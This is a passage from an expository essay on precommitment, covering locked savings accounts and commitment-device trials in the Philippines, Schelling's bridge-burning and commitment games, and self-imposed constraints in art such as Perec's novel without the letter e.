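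When her need is below 1, which happens half the time, she chooses freely and still overspends a little. With a need of 0.75, she spends $435, though in October she would have preferred $386. The floor does not prevent this because in October she cannot limit such spending without also giving up her freedom to respond to what she learns.

If her bias were stronger, at 0.5 like that of the saver with the toys, the floor in this example would rise to $450. She would then spend exactly $450 in November whatever her need, losing all her flexibility, whereas at 0.8 she keeps half of it.

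The floor alone is the best arrangement only if the likelihood of a need does not fall too quickly as the need grows. In the example, a need that is 1 percent greater may be at most about 6 percent less likely. This condition is easily met when all needs are equally likely, and almost any pattern meets it when the bias is mild. Where the condition fails, the saver can do better than a simple floor. Suppose that needs close to 0.75 are common and needs close to 0.8 are rare. She might then forbid herself to spend between $435 and $450. If she would have spent an amount in that gap, she now has to move to the nearest edge. Because most cases lie near the lower edge, she usually spends less, which is closer to what she wanted in October.

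In some such cases the best arrangement deliberately wastes money, for instance through a fee for early withdrawal, to discourage people with a slight need from acting as if it were great. Ambrus and Egorov (2012), in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, found that these cases are more common than the original analysis implied, because that analysis assumed that the person withdraws something in every period, whatever her need.

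Amador and colleagues also assume that needs have an upper limit. If needs have no limit and very great ones are likely enough, it may be best to have no rule. A saver who fears a ruinous medical bill more than her own temptation to overspend has good reason to keep her money available.

She could set up the floor herself if she had two accounts that paid the same interest, one open and one locked until December. In October she would put $400 in the locked account and $500 in the open one. She would then have to save at least $400 until December, but she could save more, and in December she could spend the $400 on anything she liked.

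A savings plan can treat emergencies separately if somebody can check them. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a similar problem in which the person who sets the rules can pay to find out the facts. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule lets people choose freely up to a threshold and ask for a check if they need more. The saver with the broken car would show the garage's estimate and get her money.

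### A locked account in Mindanao

The best-known trial of such an account took place on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank, and randomly divided 4,001 of its customers into three groups. Half were to be offered a new account, a quarter were to be visited and encouraged to save in the ordinary way, and a quarter were to receive no visit. The results come from the 1,777 customers whom interviewers managed to survey.

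The new account, called SEED (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits), paid 4 percent a year, the same as the bank's ordinary savings account. Each client chose either a date or a target sum, and could not withdraw anything until the date came or the balance reached the target. The choice was final. The bank allowed exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Each required a document, such as a hospital bill or a death certificate, so the bank could check the need with little effort, as Halac and Yared's rule requires. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

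The bank's staff offered the account to 710 people, and 202 of them (28 percent) opened one. After a year, customers who were offered the account had increased their balances by 411 pesos (about $8) more than customers who received no visit. The difference was about four-fifths of their starting balances. This average includes the many people who turned the account down. Ashraf and colleagues estimate the effect at roughly 1,700 pesos for each person who opened an account.

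The 411-peso estimate has a wide margin of error and is significant only at the 10 percent level. The trial could not separate the account's effect on average balances from that of the visit, because customers who received only encouragement also saved a little more. The difference was clearer in the share of customers whose balances grew by more than a fifth, a measure less sensitive to a few large savers. That share was 6.4 percentage points higher among customers offered the account than among those who received only encouragement.

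The account worked unevenly. Half of the 202 clients never deposited anything after the opening 100 pesos. Of the 62 people who chose a target sum, six reached it within the year. By then, 110 of the accounts with a release date had matured, and clients left the money in all but one, although some had enough to earn a higher rate in another account at the same bank.

The rules of the account explain some of this unevenness. They restricted only withdrawals, so a client could still decide each week whether to deposit anything. Depositing is the hard part for someone with a present bias, because it means giving something up now. The bank offered automatic transfers, which would have removed that weekly decision, but only two clients signed up, mainly because few used their ordinary accounts regularly enough. But 167 clients paid a small fee for a locked money box to which only the bank had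 the key, though they could easily have broken it open.

Clients could also choose what to save for. Nearly half named a celebration such as Christmas, a birthday or the local fiesta, and a fifth named education. They wrote the purpose on a certificate, but withdrawals depended only on reaching the date or the sum. A woman saving for a fiesta could decide the week before how much to spend on food, or leave the money in the bank, as almost all the clients did when their accounts matured.

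The trial also tested the theory's prediction that present-biased people would be more likely to want the account. Before the offer, interviewers asked customers whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month, and later asked them to make the same choice between six and seven months from now. About 27 percent were less patient in the near choice than in the distant one, which is the pattern expected from present bias. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. Among men the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that women in the Philippines, who usually manage the household's money, have more chances to notice the problem and more reason to solve it.

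### Penalties that people chose for themselves

If making deposits is the hard part of saving, a bank could require them. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) tested an account of this kind with another bank on Mindanao. All 913 people in the study received a free savings account with 100 pesos in it, and a personal plan with a goal, a date and a schedule of weekly or fortnightly deposits. Half of them, chosen at random, were then offered an account that made the plan binding. A quarter were offered a locked account like SEED, and for the remaining quarter the plan stayed non-binding.

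People who took the binding account chose their own penalty for failing, which went to charity. If a client fell three or more deposits behind, the bank closed the account and charged the penalty, according to *When Commitment Fails*, a blog post the same researcher wrote under the earlier name Hofmann.

By the date each person had chosen, about four months later on average, the offer of the binding account had raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, compared with 148 for the locked account. But 55 percent of the people who took the binding account defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Most of the defaulters stopped saving almost as soon as they had opened the account, so they paid the penalty without having saved much.

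John thinks these failures are more likely to have happened because clients chose penalties too small to keep them on the plan. She doubts that bad luck was the cause, because illness and lost work would have interrupted people at all stages, and most clients either stopped immediately after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan.

For example, suppose the saver with the toys has a bias of 0.5 but believes it is 0.6. She expects the toys to count as 9.6 in November against 10 for the treat, so she thinks a small penalty will be enough. In January she signs a contract that charges her 1 for withdrawing early, which she expects to reduce the treat's value to 9. But in November the toys count as only 8, so she buys the treat, pays the penalty and ends up with 9. Without the contract she would have had 10. A penalty of more than 2 would have worked, or more than 4 if the bank collected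 it later, because she would count a later penalty at half its size.

In this example she could protect herself by choosing an enormous penalty. In practice she might have a bad month and be unable to pay in, so she has a reason to choose the lowest penalty she thinks will work. If she overestimates her self-control even slightly, that penalty will be too low. John's evidence fits this explanation. People who seemed more aware of their own present bias were less likely to take the account, and those who did take it chose higher penalties and defaulted less often. These findings are correlations, because John could randomise the offer but not people's self-knowledge.

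Failure is also common with other commitment devices. John compared studies by how many people signed up and how many of those kept the commitment, and the table gives some of the figures.

| What people could sign up for | Share who signed up | Share of those who followed through | What the others lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked account (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 50% made a second deposit | Use of the money until the goal |
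| Binding deposits (John) | 27% | 45% completed the plan | The penalty they had chosen |
| Savings forfeited on failing a nicotine test after six months | 11% | 34% passed | Their savings |
| A pledge never to go 14 days without visiting a gym | 12% | 63% kept it | A stake of $58 on average |
| Doctor's visits for high blood pressure, paid for in advance | 14% | 34% went at least once | The fees |

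Signing up can still be worthwhile for people who then fail. The smoking contract that Giné and colleagues offered in the Philippines made people about 3 percentage points more likely to quit, even though two-thirds of those who signed it lost their deposits. Laura Derksen, Jason Kerwin and colleagues found the same mixture of benefits and losses in a trial of HIV testing in Malawi, published in 2025. Many of the people who put down money as a commitment lost it.

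A failed commitment does the most harm when it leaves people with less than they started with and no new choice. In John's study, 79 percent of people with the locked account never made a second deposit. Those who had chosen a target sum could not get their opening balance back unless they reached that sum, and after about two years without activity the bank's fees would begin to reduce the balance.

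### Why most people decline

In most studies, 10 to 30 percent of people offered a commitment contract accept it. Many who refuse may not need one. In the Green Bank trial, customers who already used their savings accounts regularly gained much less from the offer of SEED than others. Some people may need a contract without knowing it. A saver who believes that her bias is 0.9 expects the December toys to count as 14.4 in November, well above the treat, and sees no reason to lock up her money in January.

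Another reason, suggested by John's results, is that people who know their weakness well may see that the device on offer is too weak for them and stay away. If so, those who sign up will often be people who know they have a problem but underestimate it.

The remaining reason, from Amador and colleagues' model, is that people want to keep their money free for needs they can't foresee. In John's study, 42 percent accepted the account that only locked up deposits, but only 27 percent accepted the one that also required people to make deposits. The two groups came from the same population, and people with the stricter account had to make the deposits from incomes that could fail. But strictness does not always put people off. In *Self Control and Commitment*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2015) had participants divide a sum between an open account and a restricted one that paid the same interest,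 and varied how strict the restriction was. Of the restricted accounts, the strictest attracted the most money. Participants could lock up as much or as little as they liked and keep the rest freely available, much as the saver with $900 would.

The most recent experiment tested the wish for flexibility, though it concerned privacy and not money. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) examined why people who say they value their privacy give away personal data for very little. People who give in to temptation should want a way to bind themselves in advance, while people who are unsure what will happen to their data should want a way to change their minds later. Cofone put a price on both options in an online field experiment, and people preferred flexibility. Cofone concludes that uncertainty about the risks explains their behaviour better than temptation does. Savers have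 a clearer idea than internet users of what they stand to lose, so the result may not carry over to bank accounts. But it is a reason not to assume that everyone who turns down a commitment device has failed to notice a weakness.

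## A burnt bridge: removing a move in a conflict

A saver who locks up her money is trying to change only her own behaviour, and the shops charge her the same either way. In a conflict, the other side may react differently to someone who has fewer moves. Schelling built his 1956 essay on bargaining around this point, arguing that weakness is often strength because "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". If one side can give way, the other may press until it does.

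Schelling's best-known example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. *Bridge Burning and Escape Routes* (Pecorino, 2018) quotes the fullest version, which Schelling published in 1966. An enemy who thinks you will run may keep advancing until running is your best course. If you burn the bridge, you can only defend yourself, and the enemy "has a new calculation to make".

### Retreat, river or hill

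Suppose a general is defending a position with a river behind her and one bridge across it. If the attacker advances, she can retreat over the bridge, fight at the river or fight on the hill.

| What happens | Defender gets | Attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| He attacks and she retreats | 2 | 3 |
| He attacks and she fights at the river | 0 | −1 |
| He attacks and she fights on the hill | 1 | −1 |
| He holds back | 4 | 0 |

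We can solve such a game by starting with the last decision and working backwards. If he attacks while the bridge is standing, she will retreat, because 2 is more than 1 or 0. He can work this out, so he expects 3 from attacking and 0 from holding back, and he attacks. She ends up with 2.

Now suppose she has burnt the bridge and he knows it. If he attacks, she will fight on the hill, because 1 is more than 0. He expects to lose 1 by attacking, so he holds back, and she gets 4. This is 2 more than she would have got with the bridge intact, when she would have retreated.

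Once he attacks, her options are worth more with the bridge (2) than without it (1), as the usual account of choice implies. But that comparison takes the attack as given, and whether he attacks depends on her options.

A threat to fight would not have the same effect as burning a bridge. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster describes two generals at a border, each of whom gets 3 if nothing happens. If General I invades, General II can fight, which leaves each with 1, or give up some territory, which leaves General I with 4 and General II with 2. General II may threaten to fight, but General I knows that General II will do better by conceding after an invasion, so he ignores the threat and invades.

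The defender at the river can still choose where to fight after she burns the bridge. With these payoffs she would choose the hill, but burning the bridge doesn't commit her to it. If fog on the morning of the attack made the river the better place, she could fight there. The attacker loses 1 in either place, so he is deterred without knowing which she will choose.

Sometimes her remaining choice matters to him. Suppose a fight at the river in fog would be worth 2 to her and 1 to him. He would then attack on a foggy day, expecting her to go to the river, and the burnt bridge would no longer protect her. To deter him, she would also have to make the riverbank unusable, leaving herself only the hill. How many options she needs to remove depends on what he would gain from each one she keeps.

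### A response that leaves nothing to decide

Elster mentions that General II could also deter the invasion by building a "Doomsday machine" that launches a nuclear attack automatically if the other country invades. Similarly, the defender at the river might bury explosives that go off as soon as the attacker crosses a certain line, in which case each side would lose 10. This is the limiting case of precommitment, because the device fixes the response itself and leaves the defender no choice between the river and the hill to deliberate about.

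Both methods deter the attacker in the original game, and both give her 4. But if there is a one in ten chance that he attacks anyway, perhaps because an order is misdelivered, burning the bridge gives her 3.7 on average (nine-tenths of 4 plus a tenth of 1) and the explosives give her only 2.6. The explosives have the advantage if the attacker would gain 1 even from a fight on the hill. Burning the bridge would not stop him then, but the explosives would, because he would lose 10.

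People make retaliation automatic because nobody would want to carry it out. Schelling observed that once a threat of mutual harm has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in calling it off. An opponent who sees any room for discretion will count on that interest, so Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out a threat. But a defender who has burnt her bridge can safely keep her judgment, because she will want to fight on the hill given the options she has left.

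Schelling also collected everyday examples of automatic arrangements that take away someone's power to give in, so that there is little point in threatening them. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and lock, and banks put time locks on their vaults. At Yale, where he taught, a rule prevented instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it.

### Commitment games

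The attacker may be able to bind himself too. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, analysed the general case, in which each player can give up some actions before play begins. Such a game has two stages:

Stage 1: each player chooses a non-empty subset of his or her own actions.

Stage 2: having seen both subsets, each player chooses an action from his or her own subset.

The payoffs depend only on the actions chosen in stage 2 and are the same as in the original game. A player's strategy is a subset and a rule for what to do in stage 2 after every possible pair of subsets. In equilibrium these rules must be sensible even for pairs that never come up, because players choose their subsets by considering what would follow from each.

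At the river, the defender can keep all three actions or burn the bridge, which leaves her {river, hill}. Suppose the attacker can keep both of his actions or commit himself to {attack}, for instance by sending his troops down a road too narrow to turn around in. If they make these choices at the same time, and she still sees the attack before she responds, the payoffs are as follows, with hers first.

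| | Attacker keeps both actions | Attacker commits to attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Defender keeps the bridge | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Defender burns the bridge | 4, 0 | 1, −1 |

Two outcomes are stable. In one, she burns the bridge and he stays free to hold back. In the other, he commits to attacking and she keeps the bridge so that she can retreat. Each side would like to be the one that commits, but if both do, they fight a battle on the hill that neither wanted. She should burn the bridge only if she thinks the chance he has already committed is below two-thirds.

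Schelling described the same danger with two people who bargain by post, each of whom can make an offer binding by signing it. If their letters cross, they may be bound to incompatible prices, which prevents a sale. Elster notes that the ability to commit may only move the problem to an earlier stage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One driver could win by visibly putting on a blindfold, but the other could do the same, so choosing whether to put on a blindfold would itself become a game of Chicken.

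In these games, each player commits not to take certain actions. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, give the general with the burnt bridge as an example of someone who "still" has room to choose. They studied two players who each pick a number from a range, such as a price or a tax rate, and can narrow the range beforehand. They found that if commitment leads to a result that would not have been an equilibrium without it, at least one player ends up at the edge of the range he left himself. When a player's choice falls short of the edge, the limit does not constrain him. The saver who had to keep $400 for December was at such an edge whenever her need was great.

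Removing actions does not solve every problem between two players. In Elster's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1.5 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If one player gives up the option of defecting, the other still does better by defecting (4 against 3), so the first gets 0. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, a paper on training software agents to cooperate, point out that no commitment of this kind leads to mutual cooperation here. A conditional commitment can, because if the first player binds herself to cooperate only if the second does the same, he gets 3 by accepting and 1.5 by refusing.

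Renou found that commitment can still produce efficient results when the players meet a fixed number of times. A strategy for several rounds can itself include conditions, such as cooperating until the other player defects, so a player who limits herself to certain strategies may be committing to a conditional response.

### Rounds of commitment before play

Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, let players remove actions over several rounds. In each round, a player can give up some actions for a small loss in payoff, give up the right to make further commitments, or pass. When every player who could still commit declines to remove anything more, all the players play the game with the remaining actions.

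They applied this to games in which the players want to coordinate but may settle on a poor result. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose each gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter gets 3. Each should hunt whatever he expects the other to hunt, so both may end up hunting hares. A single free round of commitment does not rule this out, since both might commit to hares at the same time.

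Now suppose that committing reduces a hunter's payoff by 0.1. A hunter gains nothing by committing to hares if the other already has, because he can hunt hares without committing. A hunter who expects both to go after hares can do better by giving up hares himself. The other will see this and join him, and the hunter who committed will get 3.9 instead of 2. Both hunters can therefore conclude that if neither has committed, neither expects both to go after hares.

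Dutta and Ishii proved that in the Stag Hunt and in games of pure coordination, the players always reach the best result, provided the cost of committing is small and they do not randomise in the commitment rounds. They can reach it without removing any actions, because having been able to commit is enough. In the bridge game, the defender has to burn the bridge, because the attacker has no wish to coordinate with her. Dutta and Ishii note that their kind of commitment does not make the outcome more efficient in games generally.

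When Bade and colleagues allowed several rounds in their own model, the results players could reach did not change. One reason for the contrast is that the cost of committing discourages both players from committing to a poor result at the same time.

### Reasons for burning a bridge

In his 2003 article, Elster distinguished strategic from non-strategic precommitment. A strategic commitment is meant to change what somebody else does, while a non-strategic one, such as a locked savings account, is meant to affect only the person's own later conduct.

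Burning a bridge can restrain one's own side or influence an opponent. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster quotes a line from *Tarzan of the Apes* about a woman who burned her bridges because she was afraid of yielding to a giant's pleas. She was not trying to influence the giant. A commander might likewise burn a bridge because fear could make his soldiers run, or because he does not trust himself to stay. He might also want to show the enemy that his troops cannot retreat. Elster thinks this was apparently Cortés's reason for burning all his ships but one, which also let him add the sailors to his infantry.

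Elster says that one has to find out what the person intended in order to tell these explanations apart. Whether the enemy withdrew or attacked does not show whether the commander was trying to frighten him.

Ulysses bound himself because he was weak, but Elster notes that strategic precommitment can be fully rational. The defender at the river has no weakness to correct, and she would have to burn the bridge even if everyone in her army were perfectly brave.

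### Seeing and believing

A burnt bridge deters the attacker only if he knows about it, whereas a locked account works even if nobody else knows. If the defender burns the bridge at night and the attacker does not find out, he will attack in the morning and she will have to fight on the hill, for a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Schelling called a commitment that the other side cannot see or understand a "needless surrender of flexibility". Elster requires the commitment to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on. If the commitment is an automatic device, it must also be common knowledge that its owner cannot switch it off.

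The attacker need not be certain that the bridge is gone. If he thinks the probability is q, attacking gives him 3(1 − q) − q, or 3 − 4q, on average, so he will hold back if q is more than three-quarters. With the buried explosives, he would get 3 − 13q and would hold back if q were more than about a quarter. A more terrible response therefore deters an opponent who is less sure it will happen. But Schelling warned that a threat can be so awful that the other side doesn't believe it.

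The opponent must also believe that the commitment will last. Schelling's house buyer had bet that he would pay no more than $16,000, but the seller could offer the person who took the bet a small sum to cancel it. The seller could threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave that person with nothing. Once cancelled, the bet would no longer bind the buyer. Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation. No such payment can undo the burning of a bridge, although the enemy may wonder whether the army has boats.

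Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested the effect of making a commitment visible. Pairs of people had to divide 12 euros. One proposed a division, and the other set the smallest share she would accept. If the offer was lower, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When proposers could not see the minimum, they took the larger share, and responders often turned down small offers. In another version, responders could commit to a minimum that proposers saw before making their offers. In theory, responders should have demanded 10 euros, leaving proposers the same 2 euros they would get without a deal.

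Responders gained from being seen, but they asked for only about half the money and made less aggressive demands than proposers did in the original version. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this restraint. By the late rounds almost every pair reached an agreement, even when both sides could commit at the same time. Both tended to claim half, so the stalemate Schelling feared seldom happened.

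According to *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), the advantage of moving first disappears in theory if the other side observes the move with even slight error. Suppose the attacker's scouts are right 95 percent of the time, and he is already sure that the defender will burn the bridge. If they report that it is standing, he will assume that they are mistaken and hold back. The defender could then keep the bridge, which is useful for trade, and be just as safe, so he cannot sensibly be sure that she will burn it. If he is instead sure that she will keep it, he will attack even if his scouts report smoke.

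This argument depends on his being certain in advance. If he initially thinks there is an even chance that she will burn the bridge, a report that it is gone raises the probability to 95 percent, well above the 75 percent needed to stop him. One report that accurate is enough if he initially put the chance at 14 percent or more.

### Burning it too early

The title of Elster's 2003 article, *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, combines two proverbs into a warning against binding oneself too soon. The river game shows how doing so might be harmful. Suppose that in May the defender thinks she is equally likely to face either of two enemies in autumn. One is the attacker described above. The other is stronger and would gain 1 even from a fight, so he will attack whatever she does.

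If she burns the bridge in May, she will get 4 against the ordinary enemy and 1 against the strong one, or 2.5 on average. If she waits until her scouts have identified the enemy, she can burn the bridge against the ordinary one for 4 and keep it against the strong one for 2, or 3 on average. Waiting is worth 0.5 to her, which is Kreps's reason for keeping options open.

But she cannot wait indefinitely. Schelling borrowed the legal idea of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident when the other party no longer could. A strategic commitment leaves that chance with the opponent. If the defender burns the bridge after the attacker's troops have entered the narrow road, the attacker can no longer turn back, and she only makes her own position worse. A commander worried about panic has a different deadline. He must act before his soldiers take fright,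 whether or not the enemy can still turn back.

Burning a bridge can also be a mistake if it makes the army fight harder without persuading the enemy to leave. In Pecorino's model, two sides decide how much effort to put into a contest, and one of them can raise the cost of her own defeat beforehand. Suppose victory is worth 6 to each side, defeat costs 4, and doubling the ratio of one side's effort to the other's multiplies that side's odds of winning by about 2.8. His formulas then give her the following prospects, after subtracting the cost of her effort.

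| What defeat would cost her | Her chance of winning | Her result on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | −2.75 |
| 7 | 60% | −3.9 |
| 10 | The enemy gives up without a fight | 6 |

Raising her loss from defeat to 7 makes her more likely to win but leaves her worse off, because she puts in more effort and loses more if she is defeated. Pecorino proved that this always holds while both sides keep fighting. Burning the bridge helps her only if it makes the enemy give up, which can happen only if the odds of winning rise more than in proportion to effort.

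Pecorino compared this with advice he traces to Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*, to leave the enemy a way to escape. An enemy with less to lose from defeat fights less hard. In Pecorino's model, giving the enemy an escape route makes both sides better off, as long as both keep fighting. He suggests that offering asylum to a dictator might work the same way.

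## Rules an artist adopts before starting a work

Elster thought artists could also gain from having fewer options, and he devoted the third essay of *Ulysses Unbound*, "Less Is More", to decisions like a novelist's choice to write a whole book without the letter e. Unlike the general at the bridge, the novelist has no enemy to deter, and she may not have a weakness to guard against, as the saver did.

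### Two steps

Elster described the creation of a work of art as a "choice of constraints followed by choice within constraints". Smith (2024), in *Artistic Freedom Realised*, quotes this passage and applies it to films and rock music. In the second step, the artist looks for the best work that the constraints allow. Elster meant "best" in a local sense, in which no small change would improve the work, although a very different work might be better. A poet who swaps one adjective for another, reads the line aloud and swaps it back is checking whether a small change improves the poem.

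Here A is the set of all works the artist could make, and she chooses from B, the subset her constraints allow. The saver put her effort into narrowing her options and then chose easily between toys and books, whereas an artist can adopt a rule in a minute and then spend years choosing within it.

Some constraints are imposed on an artist, such as a small budget. An artist may also choose an existing set of constraints, as a director does by making a musical, or invent her own. Hitchcock invented the rule that his film *Rope* (1948) should seem to have no cuts. The cameras of the time imposed a limit on the length of a shot, so he had to disguise the joins.

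### A novel without the letter e

Georges Perec belonged to the Oulipo, a French group founded in 1960 whose members invent formal rules to write by. In 1969 he published *La Disparition*, a novel without the letter e. *Creating with Constraints* (Hasegawa, 2022) goes through the opening lines, in which a man called Anton Voyl can't sleep, turns on the light and tries to read a novel.

Because Perec had to avoid the letter e, he could use *il* (he) and the feminine article *la*, but not *elle* (she) or the masculine article *le*. The rule also excluded everyday past-tense forms such as *il a allumé* (he turned on the light), so he used the literary past, *il alluma*. He could write *ne* (not) only where French drops its e before a vowel, as in *n'arrivait pas*. Gilbert Adair's English translation, *A Void* (1994), keeps the rule. Many English past tenses end in *-ed*, so Adair tells the story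 in the present. He can't write *he*, so he repeats the hero's name, but he can still use *his* and *him*.

Suppose twenty words would fit at each place in a ten-word sentence, and the rule excludes thirteen of them. The seven left at each place still allow about 282 million sentences. Many would be nonsense, because the words also have to fit one another, but Perec still had plenty to decide. In the same scene, Perec's hero keeps stumbling over words he doesn't know, while Adair's hurls the book away in disgust.

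The rule did not determine the plot either. Perec wrote about a disappearance and named his hero with a shortened form of *voyelle*, the French word for vowel, but the rule would also have allowed a comedy about a regatta. Hasegawa adds that Perec also followed constraints he never stated, such as correct grammar and a coherent story.

HTMLGiant (2013), a literary website, contrasts constraints like Perec's with the concepts of the artist Sol LeWitt, for whom the finished work is mainly a record of the idea behind it. Like the defender's buried explosives, such a concept leaves little to decide once it is in place.

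Some of Perec's rules required things instead of forbidding them. For each chapter of *Life: A User's Manual* he listed forty-two elements to include, such as quotations, objects and activities. The list also narrowed his options, since it excluded every chapter that lacked any of the elements, but he could still decide how to work them in.

### Black and white

An imposed constraint can later become a chosen one. Elster's example is black-and-white film. Early cinematographers had to use it because they had no colour film. Once colour film became available, a director who shot in black and white was giving up a feasible option for the sake of the look.

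The change to colour took decades. Directors could use colour in the 1940s, but most films were still in black and white, so the makers of crime thrillers hardly had to choose between the two, although the dark images suited their bleak stories. Smith's exception is *Leave Her to Heaven* (1945), a Technicolor crime story whose rich colour the critic James Agee thought inappropriate.

Elster also distinguished constraints by why they exist. Someone adopts an essential constraint because it should benefit the person constrained, while an incidental constraint merely turns out to help. A director who shoots in black and white today because it makes the shadows more menacing has adopted an essential constraint. If she does it only because it is cheaper, the constraint is incidental even though she chose it, and even if the shadows turn out beautifully.

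The 78 rpm record, which held about three minutes of music, is a clearer case of an incidental constraint, since nobody set that limit to improve jazz. The critic Geoffrey O'Brien, whom Elster cites, wondered whether Count Basie's "Jumpin' at the Woodside", which lasts three minutes and eight seconds, would have been so compressed without it, but that is hard to know. Paul McCartney has praised the tight recording schedules of the Beatles' early years, but Smith points out that their later albums gained a great deal from new studio technology, which removed limits.

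Elster's 1979 definition of binding oneself excludes incidental constraints. Basie's constraint was incidental, like that of the smoker who left her pack at home by mistake, so he did not bind himself.

### Writing into a corner

A writer's own choices also become constraints. As a novel develops, Elster observed, "the constraints become—are made to become—tighter and tighter". The heroine can be anyone on the first page, but once the author has made her proud and poor, she can't cheerfully ask her landlord for money on page 200 unless something has changed her. Hasegawa notes that this holds only for writers who want plausible characters. Such constraints did not bind the Surrealists, who practised automatic writing.

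B therefore shrinks with every chapter, and it can end up empty. Elster conjectured that this is why Stendhal never finished *Lucien Leuwen*. On Elster's account, Stendhal's rigid views about how people in love should behave eventually left him no acceptable way to continue the story. Suppose a novel must reunite two estranged lovers, but he is too proud to write to her, she is too proper to write to him, and the author thinks a chance meeting would be cheating. Together these constraints may rule out every ending, even though each alone allows many.

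A simpler explanation is that Stendhal dropped this novel for no special reason. According to the London Review of Books' *The Pink and the Green*, he abandoned enough novels to fill a volume called *Romans Abandonnés*. But he had written about six hundred pages of this one, and he wrote all of *La Chartreuse de Parme* in seven weeks, so he probably did not stop for lack of energy. The conjecture is plausible but unproven.

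Even if Elster is right, Stendhal could have rewritten the earlier chapters, for example to make his hero less proud. His convictions about love were harder to change and may have constrained him more, although he never adopted them as a rule for the book.

### A lapse or a workable problem

In *Coda*, the closing chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) says that his scheme of reasons and devices for precommitment could also be applied to the essay on art, but he does not do so there. His reasons do not fit Perec well. Perec, who wrote a novel without the letter e, was not in danger of being seized by a passion, as Ulysses was.

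Some artists do foresee a lapse, usually into habit. When Schoenberg gave up traditional harmony, he avoided chords that might recall it. Raymond Queneau, who co-founded the Oulipo, argued that a poet who writes whatever comes into his head is the slave of rules he doesn't know about. Perec may have meant something similar by "I set myself rules in order to be totally free," a line quoted in The Nation's *Never-Endings*.

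The singer Nick Cave came closest to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. For the album *Grinderman* (2007), Cave took away the instruments his musicians normally played. Warren Ellis left his violin at home, and Cave, a pianist, mostly played guitar. This meets Elster's 1979 conditions for binding oneself, because Cave acted on purpose, the usual violin part was no longer possible, and leaving a violin at home is easier than having it in the studio and refusing to play it in the usual way.

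More often, artists want a problem definite enough to start on. The usual formula implies that a smaller set of options can't help, but it assumes that the author can find the best option without spending any time or effort. Suppose a writer has ten days for a story, and each day of writing adds 1 to its quality. Stricter rules leave her with poorer ideas to choose from, but she chooses faster, leaving more days to write.

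| Rule | Days spent choosing | Value of the idea she finds | Days left to write | Quality of the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Moderate | 1 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Very strict | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In this example the moderate rule is best. Smith expects that, in general, creativity is highest somewhere between too many options and too few. He therefore treats Stravinsky's claim that more constraints bring more freedom as a useful exaggeration. His evidence is a set of examples, not measurements, so it does not show how strict a particular artist's rules should be.

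A rule about content makes it easier for the writer not to go back to her other ideas, since most of them would break it. If she instead gave herself one day to choose, all those ideas would still be available on the second morning, and she would have to stop herself from returning to them.

The table also treats ideas as if artists chose them from a list. In *Poincaré's 'delicate sieve'*, Livingston (2009) looks for a position between the view that art is pure inspiration and the view that artists select from options they already know. This complicates Elster's picture of choice, but rules can work without a list of options. Perec could take whatever phrase occurred to him and discard it if it contained the letter e.

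Having fewer options does not always make the work easier. The third piece in György Ligeti's *Musica Ricercata*, for piano, uses only C, E flat, E and G. It opens with a figure on C and E flat, a minor third, which Ligeti could repeat at another pitch only on E and G. In *Dancing in chains*, Ortmann and Sydow (2017) distinguish Elster's idea that less is more from Nietzsche's idea that artists deliberately make things difficult for themselves. Nietzsche thought the Greek poets took on new constraints in order to overcome them gracefully, so that people would admire both the constraint and the victory.

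### Dropping the rule

An artist who adopted a rule to set a good problem may do well to change it if the problem turns out to be bad. Elster said that choices made within the constraints may lead the artist to go back and revise the constraints themselves. Peter Gabriel banned cymbals and hi-hat from his third solo album, released in 1980, continued the experiment on the fourth and lifted the ban for the fifth. The composer Stefano Gervasoni would modify or abandon a rule even within a single piece.

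Rules like these are not binding in Elster's 1979 sense, because nothing outside the artist's head holds them in place. Perec could have typed an e at any moment. The American novelist Ernest Vincent Wright wrote in his introduction to *Gadsby* (1939), which also avoids the letter e, that he had tied down the E bar of his typewriter. This protected him against slips, but he could have untied the bar in a few seconds if he had changed his mind.

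An artist who is free to revise her rules may drop a good one on a tired afternoon and call it a revision. Even an expert may be unable to tell a lapse from a deliberate choice. Ligeti found a departure from the system in Pierre Boulez's *Structure Ia*, and could not say whether Boulez had slipped or had rebelled on purpose. Oulipo writers sometimes break a rule deliberately, and call the exception a clinamen. Like the smoker with a private side bet, the artist is the only judge of whether an exception is justified. If she bound herself as firmly as Ulysses did, she could not make such excuses, but she also could not act on what she learned while working.

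### When the rule is part of the work

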